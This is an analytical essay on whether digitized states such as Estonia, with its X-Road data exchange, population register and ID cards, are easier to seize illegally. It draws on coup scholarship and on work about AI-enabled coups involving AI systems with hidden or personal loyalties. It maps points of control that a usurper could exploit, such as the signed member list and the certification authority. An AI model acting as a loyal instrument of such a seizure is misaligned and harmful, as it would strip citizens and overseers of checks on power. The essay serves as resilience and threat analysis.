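# Are highly digitized governments easier to seize with AI?

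## What a digital state is and what seizing one would require

A highly digitized government, or digital state, runs most of its administration through connected databases instead of paper files. Its agencies look facts up in one another's records instead of asking people for certificates. Its residents have a digital identity, a credential they use to log in to state services and sign legally binding documents. Some governments have also begun to give some of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software and accounts to carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction. Estonia, a Baltic country of about 1.3 million people, is the usual example of a digital state. Its government published its first plan for an "information society" in 1994.

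Most debate about digital government concerns cost and convenience. Less of it considers whether digitization changes how easily someone could seize the state illegally, and whether AI changes that further. Answering these questions requires knowing what the government's databases do and what someone seizing power would want from them.

### How a birth becomes a payment

From 1977, British parents claimed child benefit, a regular payment towards the cost of raising a child, by posting a paper form, and waited up to 16 weeks for the first money. Those figures come from *All grown up*, the press release in which HMRC, the tax authority, announced online claims in 2024. In a typical paper state, a registrar writes the birth into a book and issues a certificate, the parent posts it with the claim form, a clerk compares the two, and somebody authorises the payment. Any of these people can lose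 the papers, but they can also notice that something is wrong, or refuse to do their part.

In Estonia, hospitals send the medical birth certificate straight to the population register, so parents who come to register the birth need no paper certificate, according to a leaflet from East Tallinn Central Hospital (2020). Every night a program at the Social Insurance Board, the agency that pays benefits, queries the population register for new births. When it finds one, it takes the parents' names, queries the tax authority about their income and work, checks several other databases, and calculates which benefits the family can receive. The parents get an email that congratulates them on the baby by name and sends them to a website, where they confirm an offer that the program has already filled in. Logging in counts as a signature. The Board's own account of the service, in the OECD's *Pro-active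 Family Benefits* (2019), put the old procedure at about two hours of work per application, counting officials' and parents' time, whereas a parent now spends about 30 seconds.

Parents may not even need to click to receive the allowance for a second child. As of September 2026, the *Family Benefits Act* (2016) of Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, automatically grants the monthly allowance of 80 euros to whichever parent already receives it for an earlier child of the same couple. That parent keeps it unless they waive it, or the other parent applies, within 14 days.

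Most countries fall somewhere between the British form and the Estonian email. Germany is moving towards the email. The Bundestag's *Kindergeld*, an explainer in simple German, describes a government bill that would pay child benefit without an application from March 2027 for second and later children and from November 2027 for first children. The bill was not yet law when the explainer was written.

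The population register at the start of the Estonian chain is a register in the strict sense, an official database whose entries have legal effect. Under the Riigikogu's *Population Register Act* (2017), officials must presume that its data are correct and rely on them when performing their public duties. The tax office, the clinic and the benefits agency therefore have to act on a wrong entry until someone corrects it.

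Fewer and fewer paper records are also available to correct the digital register. In its answers to the *General Organization Questionnaire* (2023) from CIEC, an international body on civil status, Estonia's Interior Ministry reported that officials stopped making paper birth records in July 2010 but kept printing the digital entries as a backup until the end of 2022. Since January 2023 they have printed only marriages and divorces, so new birth records exist only in the digital register. Agencies entitled to the data get it through X-Road, the shared software that connects Estonia's databases.

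### Stopping the state and running it

Disruption means stopping a state function from working. If the nightly query fails, for example, parents wait for their money, and the Board's staff go back to taking applications by hand if they still can. Command means making a state function carry out one's own orders and having those orders obeyed. Somebody has command if he decides which families the program will pay, or deletes a critic from the population register, and the agencies act accordingly. Disruption can be enough for an extortionist, but a person who wants to govern needs command. Disruption may even hinder him, since he will inherit whatever he breaks.

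A coup is an illegal seizure of executive power by a small group, usually from inside the state. In an AI-enabled coup, the group, or even a single person, uses AI systems to do work that would otherwise require many people's cooperation.

The second definition follows *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt one, and they trace the danger to AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties and exclusive access to powerful AI. They start by noting that even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can all refuse to help. Scholars of ordinary coups have studied for decades how plotters get that help, and they disagree about the answer.

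### What a seizure of power needs

The strategist Edward Luttwak published a mock manual for plotters in 1968, which *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) credits with influencing nearly everyone's thinking about coups. The revised edition, *Coup d'État* (Luttwak, 2016), describes the modern state as to some extent a "machine". A large bureaucracy can only function by dividing its work among departments, each with standard procedures and a chain of command. Officials carry out an order if it comes from the right source at the right level. Plotters exploit this habit both to seize power and to govern. They infiltrate a small but critical part of the apparatus, use it to seize the "controlling levers" over the rest, and then govern through those levers.

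Seizing a lever of the state is therefore useful only to the extent that the state behaves like a machine. Luttwak thinks a coup is very difficult in the most advanced countries because officials use discretion about which orders are proper. He writes that nothing would prevent a coup in Britain, but the plotters would soon lose power, because the public and the bureaucracy understand the legal basis of government and would act to restore it. In some other states, the bureaucracy is so small and so close to the ruler that it leaves no room for a coup. The vulnerable states are those in between, whose administrations are large and unreflective.

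In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh instead emphasizes what officers expect one another to do. He compiled 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concludes that a coup resembles a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects everyone else to choose. Officers rarely want to fight their own army. They want to be on the winning side, which is the one most officers believe will win. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) recounts that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him their political views had little to do with their choice.

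This explains why coup plotters have long been so intent on seizing radio stations. In an interview in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh stresses that a broadcast reaches everyone at once, so each listener knows that all the others have heard the same thing. Plotters who announce that they are in control are usually lying at the time, but the claim becomes true if enough commanders believe it. Davidson, in the 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), uses the same logic to explain how a tenth of an army can win even if the other nine tenths dislike the plotters, since none of them can safely find out how the others feel.

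Orbach criticizes Singh's account because seven of its eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and because ideology did matter in the coups Orbach has studied himself. In Japan in 1936, the rebels lost any chance of success once the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station and broadcast their victory, yet the president reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Luttwak now agrees that seizing "the radio station" gains plotters little. These objections weaken the claim that whoever controls broadcasting wins. They do much less to weaken the underlying idea that a coup's outcome depends on whether people expect it to succeed, since the Turkish president also had to convince people that the coup was failing.

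Put together, the two accounts yield three requirements for a lasting seizure of power.

- **Force, or its absence.** Soldiers and police must act for the plotters or at least stay in barracks. Hungary's revolutionaries of 1956 quickly controlled the army, the police and the radio, Luttwak notes, and still lost, because the force that counted was the Soviet army.
- **Obedience.** Officials, judges, managers and the public have to follow the new orders, out of conviction, fear, or the belief that everyone else will.
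- **A working administration.** Someone has to collect taxes, pay wages and keep track of who owns what. In Luttwak's poorer states the man at district headquarters keeps his authority after a coup "so long as he can pay the salaries" and has links to the capital. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that ended up handing power back because the country was doing badly and the rest of society would no longer cooperate.

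Digital systems most directly affect the administration. Whoever controls a population register can look up where people live, and other databases show who owns which company and who has paid tax, but none of these can physically hold a road junction or arrest a minister. Digital systems also affect obedience. Salaries buy some of it, and where software pays families automatically, no clerk has to obey for the payments to go out.

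### Two views of the digital state

One of two common positions on these systems is that control of a few of them now extends to every function of the state. Estonia's handling of births is good evidence for this. Once a birth is in the population register, that single entry starts every later service, as Egon Veermäe, head of the Social Insurance Board, explained in ERR News' *Parents no longer have to apply for family benefits*. A false entry can therefore start the same services, and a deletion can stop them. The agencies that provide them will not catch the change by comparing documents, because they no longer ask for any.

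Luttwak compares power in a centralized state under a narrow elite to a well-guarded treasure, and power in a sophisticated democracy to an atmosphere that nobody can grab. He does not apply his ideas to software, but shared registers may concentrate some of that diffuse power back into a form that can be seized. They also replace officials who can weigh an order with programs that carry it out. Luttwak thinks advanced states have outgrown this machinelike behaviour.

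Centralizing part of a government for a sensible purpose can make the state easier to seize, even without computers, as happened in South Korea. In 1977, at American urging, the country merged the separate security services of its army, navy and air force into one command to respond better to North Korean commando raids. Two years later, after an assassin killed the president, the head of the merged command, General Chun Doo Hwan, used it to take power, bypassing his superiors. Luttwak is certain that this could not have happened with three competing services.

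The opposite position is that digital states survive shocks that break paper-based ones. Raieste, Rebane and colleagues (2024) argue this at length in *Government Resilience in the Digital Age*, a white paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, the software company Nortal and two Estonian public bodies. Paper records sit in one building, and the staff who keep them have to be there too. By the white paper's count, nearly 30% of European governments postponed elections during the pandemic. A state with digital registers can copy them, let its staff work from anywhere and, with enough preparation, run its core services from another country even after losing its territory. It can also use cryptographic records so that even the people who maintain the data can't alter it without leaving a trace.

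This is a serious argument when extended to coups. Plotters who storm a ministry capture very little if its data and services exist elsewhere. If they falsify a register, comparing it with an untouched copy abroad shows what they changed. Raieste and colleagues mention using such copies to restore legitimate government and rule out tampering.

The white paper's lead author is a senior vice president at Nortal, which sells these systems. Nortal's *Estonia moves towards a seamless society with proactive public services* presents the family-benefit service as the company's own solution. This commercial interest is a reason to check the white paper's argument, but it doesn't refute it. The larger problem is that the white paper is about continuity, not coups. Its scenarios are disasters, wars and cyberattacks, with one short passage on threats from inside. It also concedes a good deal to the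 other side, saying that "hostile control of just a few key critical registries" could throw a government into turmoil and that an adversary could delete people or companies, change property rights or alter the state's finances.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Resilience in the white paper's sense protects services against disruption, such as a flood. It doesn't protect them against a usurper who holds valid credentials, because the services would keep running under the usurper's control.

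### Who might try

An outside attacker, such as a foreign state or a criminal group, has to break into the government's systems. A break-in might let it stop a payment system or corrupt a register, but would not put soldiers in the capital or give officials a reason to obey. Disrupting the government is therefore much easier for an outsider than taking control of it.

An insider with access starts much closer to seizing a digital state, because their login is genuine and their instructions look routine. The insider could be a database administrator, a contractor, a senior official or an officer. Luttwak's plotters are insiders of this sort, people within the state but outside the government. They still need armed units to join them or stand aside, and everyone else to believe they have won.

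A sitting leader who exceeds his lawful power needs to seize the least. He already directs the police and pays the wages, and his orders come from the expected source with the required authority. Political scientists call this an executive coup or self-coup. It usually happens gradually, as the leader fills the courts and parliament with loyalists until no check on his power remains. Davidson cites Venezuela as the most complete example. He thinks mature democracies, which have held up well against military coups, look less secure against executive coups.

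Estonia's Interior Ministry can legally compel the operator of the population register to carry out an instruction that the operator finds unlawful. Under the Riigikogu's act on the population register, in the version in force in 2024, the operator must first refuse the instruction and report it to the data protection authority and to the agency that coordinates state information systems. If the ministry repeats the instruction in writing, the operator must comply and report it again.

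## How government databases are connected, and what control of the connection gives

The ministry's power to repeat an instruction until the operator obeys covers only one register. Most public services need facts from several, and Estonian agencies get those facts from one another through X-Road (X-tee in Estonian). X-Road is a data exchange layer, which means the software agencies use to exchange data and the rules that go with it. Whether someone who controlled X-Road would also control the registers connected to it depends on how the layer works.

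Estonia launched X-Road in December 2001 to connect state databases that had developed separately since the early 1990s. Combining them in one large warehouse was not an option, for organizational and privacy reasons, according to *Protecting a Federated Database Infrastructure Against Denial-of-Service Attacks*, by Ansper, Buldas and other engineers at the Estonian company Cybernetica. The result is a federated system, in which each agency keeps its own database and answers requests from others. In a centralized system, many agencies' data or servers sit in one place under one operator.

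X-Road carried about 21 million requests a day among 1,083 organizations from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Nortal's *X-Road Insights*, which is based on the public logs.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a 65-year-old man claims a pension, and the pension agency needs his date of birth from the population register. The steps below follow the X-Road security specification (2019, revised 2025) and *X-tee haldus ja töökindlus* (2021), a report by Estonia's national audit office, Riigikontroll.

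1. An official or a program at the pension agency enters the request in the agency's own system. The agency decides which of its staff may do this. X-Road itself only identifies organizations, so the register largely has to trust the agency about who is asking and why.
2. The agency's security server, a gateway between its internal network and the internet, signs the request with the agency's key and opens an encrypted connection to the register's security server. Anyone who altered the request on the way would break the signature.
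3. The two servers check each other's certificates. An approved certification authority, a body that vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a named person or machine, must have issued the certificate. It must also match the official list of members and still be valid.
4. The register's server checks its access rule. It refuses everyone by default, so the agency that keeps the register must have explicitly allowed the pension agency to use this service. The pension agency can't browse, either. It can only send types of query that the register's keeper has prepared in advance.
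5. The register's server sends back a signed answer. Both servers log the exchange, and about once a minute each of them gets a time-stamping authority to certify that its new log entries existed at that moment.

The message travels directly from one server to the other, so X-Road's operator never handles or stores the man's date of birth.

### What the members share

Each member keeps its own data, access rules and logs, but all members depend on a central server run by the Information System Authority, known by its Estonian initials, RIA. The server publishes a signed list of the members, their security servers, and the certification and time-stamping authorities they should trust. Members also depend on those authorities. At the time of the audit, one private company, SK ID Solutions, provided both certification and time-stamping.

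Exchange can continue for a time after one of these shared parts fails, because every security server works from a local copy of the list. *Resisting Failure* (2020), from the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), the Estonian-Finnish body that develops the software, gives the standard settings. A security server fetches a new list every minute and treats its copy as valid for ten minutes, after which it stops processing messages. It can go without time-stamps for four hours. Each country can choose its own settings, and NIIS strongly recommends extending the ten minutes to hours or days. Estonia's limit was six hours when Ansper and colleagues described the system.

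These grace periods protect against a breakdown but do very little against a takeover, because a usurper would keep the central server running and the members would fetch his new list within minutes.

That list is the most valuable thing at the centre because the operator can use it to block a single member without affecting the rest. X-Road's designers included this feature so that the operator could isolate a server that intruders had taken over. Someone who seized control of the list could disconnect the courts, or a city government that refused to cooperate, while pensions and prescriptions continued as usual. This would help a person who wants to govern, because it punishes one institution and leaves the others working for him.

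The registers also use the list to identify the pension agency, by comparing the agency's certificate with it. Somebody who controlled both the list and the key that signs it could therefore make an impostor appear to be the agency, and the registers would give the impostor whatever they normally give the real one. The operator's inability to read messages in transit therefore protects the data less than it seems to, although the registers would log requests that the real agency had no record of sending.

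### Singapore's common platforms

Singapore relies much more on a central agency. In 2016 it set up the Government Technology Agency, or GovTech, to build and run digital systems for the whole public service. Ministries are still responsible for their own data and policies, but they build many of their services from GovTech's components. These include Singpass, the national digital identity, and Myinfo, which fills in forms with data the government already holds. Agencies can share data through a common gateway called APEX, whereas X-Road's members connect to each other directly. GovTech also offers agencies a standard way to rent computers from commercial cloud companies under GovTech's security controls. In 2018 the government said it would move most of its less sensitive systems to commercial clouds within five years.

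Singapore also announced in 2016 that it would remove direct web access from the roughly 100,000 computers public servants used for work. From 2017, officials had to browse on separate devices. Public hospitals had not yet made this change when intruders copied the records of about 1.5 million patients in 2018. The government then temporarily separated the hospitals' computers from the internet too. Exemptions may have increased since then, because people who work in commercial clouds need some route to the internet.

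Keeping databases separate makes them harder to break into from outside, but it doesn't protect them from an administrator who already has access, or from a minister who gives that administrator an order.

The case for centralizing is that a small number of skilled people can secure everything to the same standard. Without it, security can be uneven, as it has been in Estonia. RIA complained in *Küberturvalisus 2018* (2018), its yearbook on 2017, that many local governments were not meeting mandatory basic security requirements, even though their staff worked with the population register. The auditors later found that none of the state agencies they examined checked whether a private company had adequate security before agreeing to give it data. Some agencies didn't sign data agreements at all.

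### Counting what a pension claim depends on

Suppose the pension agency needs more than the man's date of birth. It also gets the years he worked from the employment register, his contributions from the tax register, and his time as a conscript, which counts towards his pension, from the military register. In the federated version, a different body keeps each of the four registers, counting the one with his date of birth. In the centralized version, one operator hosts all four along with the pension agency's system, and the operator's administrators can open any of them. Singapore is somewhere between the two because its agencies keep some control over their own systems.

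The table gives the smallest number of separately run components that someone would have to control in each case. Components are separately run if their administrators answer to different managers.

| Aim | Federated | Centralized |
|---|---|---|
| Read this man's four answers | 1: the pension agency | 1: the host |
| Copy all four registers in full | 4: each register's keeper | 1: the host |
| Stop this claim | 1: the pension agency or any of the four keepers | 1: the host |
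| Stop all exchange between agencies | 1: X-Road's operator or a sole trust-service provider, after a delay | 1: the host |
| Cut the pension and leave no conflicting record | 2: the employment and tax registers | 1: the host, if it also holds the logs and backups |

Federation helps most against bulk copying. Someone who takes over the pension agency can retrieve only the register data that the agency is allowed to see, one person at a time. Exposing all the registers would require security failures at all four of the separate organizations that keep them.

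This arrangement doesn't give the same protection against someone stopping the claim, and may even make that easier. The agency needs answers from all four registers, so the claim stalls when any one of them is down. A centralized host can fail too, and then every system on it goes down together. In 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre took down hundreds of systems.

The last row needs more explanation. An official at the pension agency could enter a lower figure, but the four registers would still have signed records of the data they sent, and anyone who redid the calculation would find the discrepancy. Falsifying the employment register works better, because the register would then send the false data with a genuine signature. But the false data would still conflict with the tax register, which shows contributions for years when the man supposedly had no job, so someone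 would have to change both registers to remove the conflict.

In Estonia the tax authority keeps both of those registers, so the number in the table falls from two to one. The number of databases in a federated system can therefore be a poor guide to how many people would have to cooperate to misuse it. The man is also a check, since he presumably remembers where he worked and can ask for a correction.

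All these numbers are for someone who wants to avoid detection. A sitting leader who is purging his opponents may not care whether they notice that their pensions have shrunk, and may even want them to notice.

### Where the concentration comes back

X-Road is also more concentrated than it looks in a diagram. At the end of 2020 it had 725 member organizations but only 164 security servers, according to Riigikontroll, an average of more than four members per server. Many small bodies lack the money or staff for their own server, and they can reach the registers through another member. Ministries have IT centres that run systems for their agencies. Five systems accounted for about 44% of all queries in July 2020, led by the employment register with 13%.

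The members also run the same software, so a flaw in X-Road's code could exist on every security server at once, whoever owns it. In RIA's yearbook on 2017, its head of research, Kaur Virunurm, wrote of technology in general that a few firms dominate chips, operating systems and online services, so a security flaw affects systems all over the world at once. He called this being held hostage by a monoculture.

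Software shared in this way failed in Estonia on 1 January 2026. When the year changed, a common library for digital signatures stopped accepting confirmations that certificates were valid, according to RIA's *January in cyberspace* (2026). People could not sign with ID cards, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, although these are separate products. Ambulance crews wrote their records with pen and paper, and customers of four banks could not make transfers. Everything was working again by the afternoon. X-Road itself did not fail, but the case is a clear example of a common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate components fail together because they share a cause.

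Backup equipment can also fail for the same reason as the main equipment. In late 2017 a power unit broke down at a telecom company's site in Pärnu and cut the data connection of agencies under the social affairs and interior ministries. RIA wrote that the backup connection depended on the same power unit. Because of the cost, the agencies had not paid for a second line from another company.

A single operator, RIA, runs the central server, admits members, handles security incidents and supervises members' compliance, and it can restrict or end their membership. The auditors interviewed RIA's data exchange and supervision departments and found that, for several tasks, each thought the other was responsible. For example, the data exchange department thought the supervision department checked that the information organizations gave when they joined was correct, but the supervision department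 said it did not.

RIA had already recognized its dependence on SK ID Solutions as a risk and begun preparing an alternative source of certificates and time-stamps. By June 2026 it was providing a time-stamping service itself. A second supplier makes a stoppage less likely, but if that supplier is also the operator, the same organization maintains the list and certifies when log entries were made.

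Ansper and colleagues faced a similar conflict when they considered how to prepare X-Road for war. They proposed backup centres with copies of the keys that sign the list, so that a spare could take over immediately if the main centre was destroyed. Each copy makes the system harder to stop, but whoever holds one could impersonate the centre.

### How often the shared parts have failed

X-Road's shared parts have been reliable. The auditors found one interruption with a significant effect between April 2017 and April 2020, which happened in 2017. Individual members had worse outages that year. RIA's yearbook mentions outages in the prescription centre, the health insurance register and the health insurance fund's services, one of which lasted more than a day. This fits the theory that a federated system has many local failures and few system-wide ones.

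More recently, a single mistake disrupted several central services at once. RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* reports that a configuration error during a change at a data centre took down X-Road services, the state's web portal and the national login service from 5.35 to 5.52 pm on 17 December 2025. RIA's *June in cyberspace* (2026) reports incidents that month in RIA's time-stamping service for X-Road and, separately, in the Government Cloud. It attributes the month's disruptions to public services to a mixture of software updates, human error, misconfiguration and denial-of-service attacks.

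None of these failures lasted long enough to test what agencies would do without X-Road for a week. The auditors thought most public services would become much harder or impossible to provide. Few of the agencies they examined had another way to get the data. Some could build a direct connection to a particular register, but this would usually take hours or days and help with only a few databases. RIA said it had tested restoring X-Road's central parts, but it had kept no records of the tests. After the audit, it promised to run them regularly.

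The evidence so far comes from accidents. Nobody is known to have seized X-Road's central server, and a 17-minute misconfiguration is little guide to how long members would take to notice a false list.

### Logs when the abuser runs the oversight

Defenders of digital government often answer worries about insiders by pointing to the logs. X-Road leaves a signed record at both ends of every exchange, whereas a paper file doesn't record who has read it. These records are tamper-evident, meaning that somebody can still change them but can't hide the change from a person who checks.

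The method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single character of the data produces a different fingerprint. In the simplest kind of tamper-evident log, each new fingerprint covers the latest entry together with the previous fingerprint:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, mₙ)*

Here *mₙ* is the newest entry, *H* is the hash function and *hₙ* is the resulting fingerprint. Altering entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate all of them, so the forged log will look consistent. Others can detect the forgery only by comparing the log with a fingerprint saved before the change, so the protection depends on giving fingerprints to people the forger doesn't control.

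Long logs are usually hashed as a tree. The computer hashes each entry into a fingerprint, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one remains. Proving that an entry belongs to the tree takes one additional fingerprint per level, which would be 27 for the 133 million queries that X-Road handled in July 2020. Because hashing is done in batches, the time-stamping authority doesn't have to process each message separately, and its workload depends on the number of security servers, not on the traffic.

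Logs of this kind are useful for settling disputes about what one organization sent another. If the organization that keeps the population register denies supplying a certain date of birth, the pension agency can produce the signed and time-stamped answer. Both organizations keep a copy of the record, so a clerk who deletes one copy does not affect the other.

The logs are much less useful for judging whether an exchange should have happened. If a register contains a false entry, the log accurately records the false answer it returned. If an official looks up a journalist's address for an improper reason, the query looks like any other authorized query in the log. Someone has to ask the official for the reason, but Riigikontroll found that only a few members checked how others were using their data.

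Logs can also be missing, and fingerprints can't be used to check queries that nobody recorded. X-Road's standard settings record the full content of messages, but a member's administrator can turn that off or install the security server without the message log. By default, the server deletes archived entries from its database after 30 days, and the administrator is responsible for moving the archive files to long-term storage.

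Even a complete and accurate log helps only if someone reads it and is willing to act. If a clerk misuses data, that person may be a supervisor, the data protection authority or a prosecutor. If a minister orders the misuse, these people may work for him or owe him their jobs. Under the population register's rules, the operator reports an unlawful instruction and then carries it out, which would leave a clear record of who gave the order without stopping it. RIA's supervisors would be investigating colleagues in their own agency.

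The logs might even help a usurper. A request can include the identity of the official who made it, and the security server stores the content unencrypted unless the administrator chooses otherwise. A usurper who had taken over an agency could search the archive for officials who had been looking into his companies or had stopped processing his orders.

This would be harder if each agency regularly published its latest fingerprint in a newspaper or deposited it with a court abroad. A new government could then not rewrite earlier entries without being detected, and the fingerprints would reveal nothing about the people in the log. The government could still openly misuse the registers from then on, but a successor or a foreign court could at least prove what the records had contained before.

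## Digital identity systems and the keys behind them

Each organization that uses X-Road checks the identity of its own people. In Estonia, officials and other residents prove who they are with a digital identity, held on the chip of a national ID card or used through a phone. Anyone able to use other people's identities could give instructions in their names. Cancelling those identities could stop the owners from giving instructions at all.

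### How a card signs a document

According to a University of Tartu course page, the card's chip stores two secret numbers, called private keys. One is for logging in and the other for signing, and the owner unlocks each with its own PIN. Each private key has a matching public key, which anyone may see and use to check that a login or signature was made with the private key. Working out the private key from the public one should take too long to be practical.

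Until 2017, newer Estonian cards used a method called RSA, which is based on prime numbers. The chip picks two very large primes, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them:

*N = p × q*

The chip publishes *N* and keeps the primes secret. When the owner signs a contract, the computer calculates the contract's hash, *h*. The chip raises *h* to a secret power, *d*, and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*:

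*s = hᵈ mod N*

The result, *s*, is the signature. Anyone can raise *s* to a published power, again keep the remainder, and see whether they get *h* back. If somebody has changed a word of the contract, the numbers won't match. Calculating *d* requires the primes *p* and *q*, so RSA is safe only as long as nobody can factor *N*.

The arithmetic doesn't show whose key it is, so a certification authority signs a certificate, a small file linking the public key to a name. Before accepting a login, a bank or agency checks the certificate and confirms that the authority hasn't suspended or revoked it. Unlike a suspension, a revocation can't be reversed. In Estonia, the Police and Border Guard Board issues the cards. In 2017, SK ID Solutions, the company that also supplied X-Road's certificates, certified the keys on them.

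### One key, many keys, or the authority itself

A thief with one person's key can do whatever that person can do online. For most victims, the main risk is losing money from their bank account. According to a University of Tartu blog post about the security researcher Arnis Parsovs, dozens of people a month were losing money to fraudsters who tricked them into misusing Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, the two phone-based identities. A key belonging to someone who can change the land register is more useful to a usurper. In either case, the authority cancels the certificate and the owner gets a new key.

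Many keys can fail together because a state usually buys its cards from one manufacturer. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, studied certificates from the public repository and found that the manufacturer had sometimes generated private keys outside the chip, which the security requirements forbade. In several cases it had put the same private key on different people's cards, so the cardholders could impersonate one another. Postimees reported in *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* that the manufacturer had generated keys outside the chip for more than 70,000 cards. About 12,500 of these were still in circulation at the time, and their owners had two weeks to replace them.

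A usurper who controls the certification authority can make a new key and have the authority certify that it belongs to the finance minister, without stealing or breaking any existing key. The minister's card would still work, so she might not notice for some time. Outsiders might spot the extra certificate in a public repository, as Parsovs spotted the manufacturer's mistakes, but the authority could choose not to publish it.

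The same usurper can also cancel identities. A person whose certificates no longer work can't use online banking, sign a contract or, if she is a doctor, open her patients' records. The usurper can do this without sending police, and to a thousand people as easily as to one. Impersonation works best unnoticed, but victims of cancellation find out at their next login. They can then complain if there is still someone independent to hear them.

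In November 2017, the head of Estonia's police board suspended the certificates of 760,000 identity cards, although for a good reason.

### The card crisis of 2017

The problem began with chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. In January 2017 a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that RSA keys made by these chips followed a pattern. Infineon's software took a shortcut in choosing the primes, which left far fewer possibilities to search. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could calculate a private key from the public key alone, without touching the card. It estimated that breaking a key of the length Estonia used would cost $20,000 to $40,000 on rented computers. The calculation would take one processor core about 141 years, but an attacker could divide it among thousands of cores. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*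 put the cost of the electricity alone at about $1,000.

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. Estonia learned of it only on 30 August, from the researchers. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president, complained in IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* that neither Infineon nor the card's manufacturer, Gemalto, had warned the country. Earlier that year, a national exercise had simulated a flaw in the digital identity, though the officials in charge of the identity had insisted that this would never happen, according to one of the ten officials interviewed in Carmichael (2025), *Lessons from small and highly-digitalised Estonia*.

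Carmichael says about two-thirds of the cards were affected. The official figures are slightly lower, at 760,000 to 800,000 of 1.3 million cards, or around 60%. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas announced the problem at a press conference six days after the researchers' warning.

The state could not easily solve the problem by blocking every affected card at once, because it depended on the cards. According to Valtna-Dvořák's *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (2020), mass revocation would have disrupted health systems, the tax authority's online services, financial transactions, and the platform on which government bodies exchange documents. Some services accepted no other login. Cybernetica estimated that designing, certifying and handing out new cards would have taken at least a year. In *When shutdown is no option*, Skierka (2023) named this predicament the "digital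 government continuity paradox". Skierka calls electronic identification "an indispensable pillar of Estonia's digital society" in a passage that Carmichael quotes.

Luckily for Estonia, the chips could also make keys using elliptic curve cryptography, which the flaw did not affect. Engineers wrote an update that switched the cards to this method, and owners could install it at home with an ordinary card reader. RIA acknowledged in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that the country would have suffered much more if the cards had had only one method.

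The update was not ready before the October local elections, in which people could vote online with the affected cards. Carmichael reports that some officials wanted to drop internet voting, but others quickly dismissed the idea. Officials argued publicly that large-scale vote fraud was "not conceivable" because of the cost, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017).

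The researchers' figures mostly support them. Forging 5,000 votes would have cost $100 million to $200 million on rented computers. An attacker who already owned the computers would have spent far less, but needed about four million processor cores running for two months. Internet voting went ahead, and about as many people used it as before.

The cost argument is much weaker if a plotter needs only a few identities. For the price of a car, he could have signed documents as a particular judge, or logged in as an official who could change a register.

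When the researchers published a summary on 16 October, the police board still saw no reason to suspend any certificates, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017). By 2 November the government had decided to suspend certificates, and the suspension took effect at midnight on 3 November. In a statement on id.ee (2017), the state's ID-card website, Ratas said that nobody was known to have stolen an identity but that the threat had "become real". The publicity had drawn the attention of international criminal networks.

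Remote renewal had opened three days earlier and immediately run into technical problems. Cybernetica explains that the update system already existed but could not handle so many cards at once. From 3 to 5 November, the government therefore limited renewal to the roughly 35,000 people who needed the card for work, including doctors, justice officials and the staff who register births and deaths. The bank LHV (2017) told customers in *Important information for ID-card users* that they could not use a suspended card to log in to an internet bank. The health minister warned of disruption in hospitals, although pharmacies could still fill digital prescriptions for people who showed the card.

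The police extended their opening hours and set up temporary counters in shopping centres. By 8 December, owners had updated about 327,000 cards, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives a final count of 494,000, or 95% of the cards that people used electronically. On 1 April 2018 the state revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards. About 30,000 of their owners had used them online in the previous year.

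RIA said that to its knowledge nobody had abused an identity through the flaw. Its staff had tried to exploit the flaw themselves and had watched criminal marketplaces. Carmichael reports that they found a tool for sale there after the decision to suspend. RIA's claim is plausible, because the attack was expensive and easier frauds were available, but it would be hard to prove. A signature made with a calculated key is identical to a genuine one, and calculating the key leaves no trace on the owner's card. Victims might never learn that somebody had read a file, though they would notice an empty bank account.

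Signatures from before the crisis remained valid. Estonian digital signatures carry a time-stamp, so people could show that they had signed a contract before anyone knew about the flaw.

### Who issues Singpass and UAE Pass

During the crisis, Estonians could switch to Mobile-ID, which gained 26,000 users, bringing its total to 160,000. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates rely more heavily on a single product.

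In Singapore, the National Certification Authority issues a certificate when someone sets up the Singpass app, as Singpass' *What is an authentication certificate?* explains. The authority is Assurity Trusted Solutions, a company wholly owned by GovTech. GovTech also runs Singpass, so the login system and the body that certifies its users ultimately answer to the same management. In April 2025, GovTech counted more than 2,700 services connected to Singpass and 41 million transactions a month.

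A Singpass login certificate lasts one year. If the user does not renew it, the app resets and has to be set up again. A government could therefore exclude someone by refusing the renewal, without formally cancelling anything.

Singapore now also lets people log in to Singpass with a passkey, a phishing-resistant credential stored on the user's device. GovTech Singapore's *Singpass Launches Passkeys* also mentions community centre counters where staff help people in person. The counters are useful to somebody who has lost a phone, but both options are ways into Singpass and offer no independent route for someone whom Singpass has shut out.

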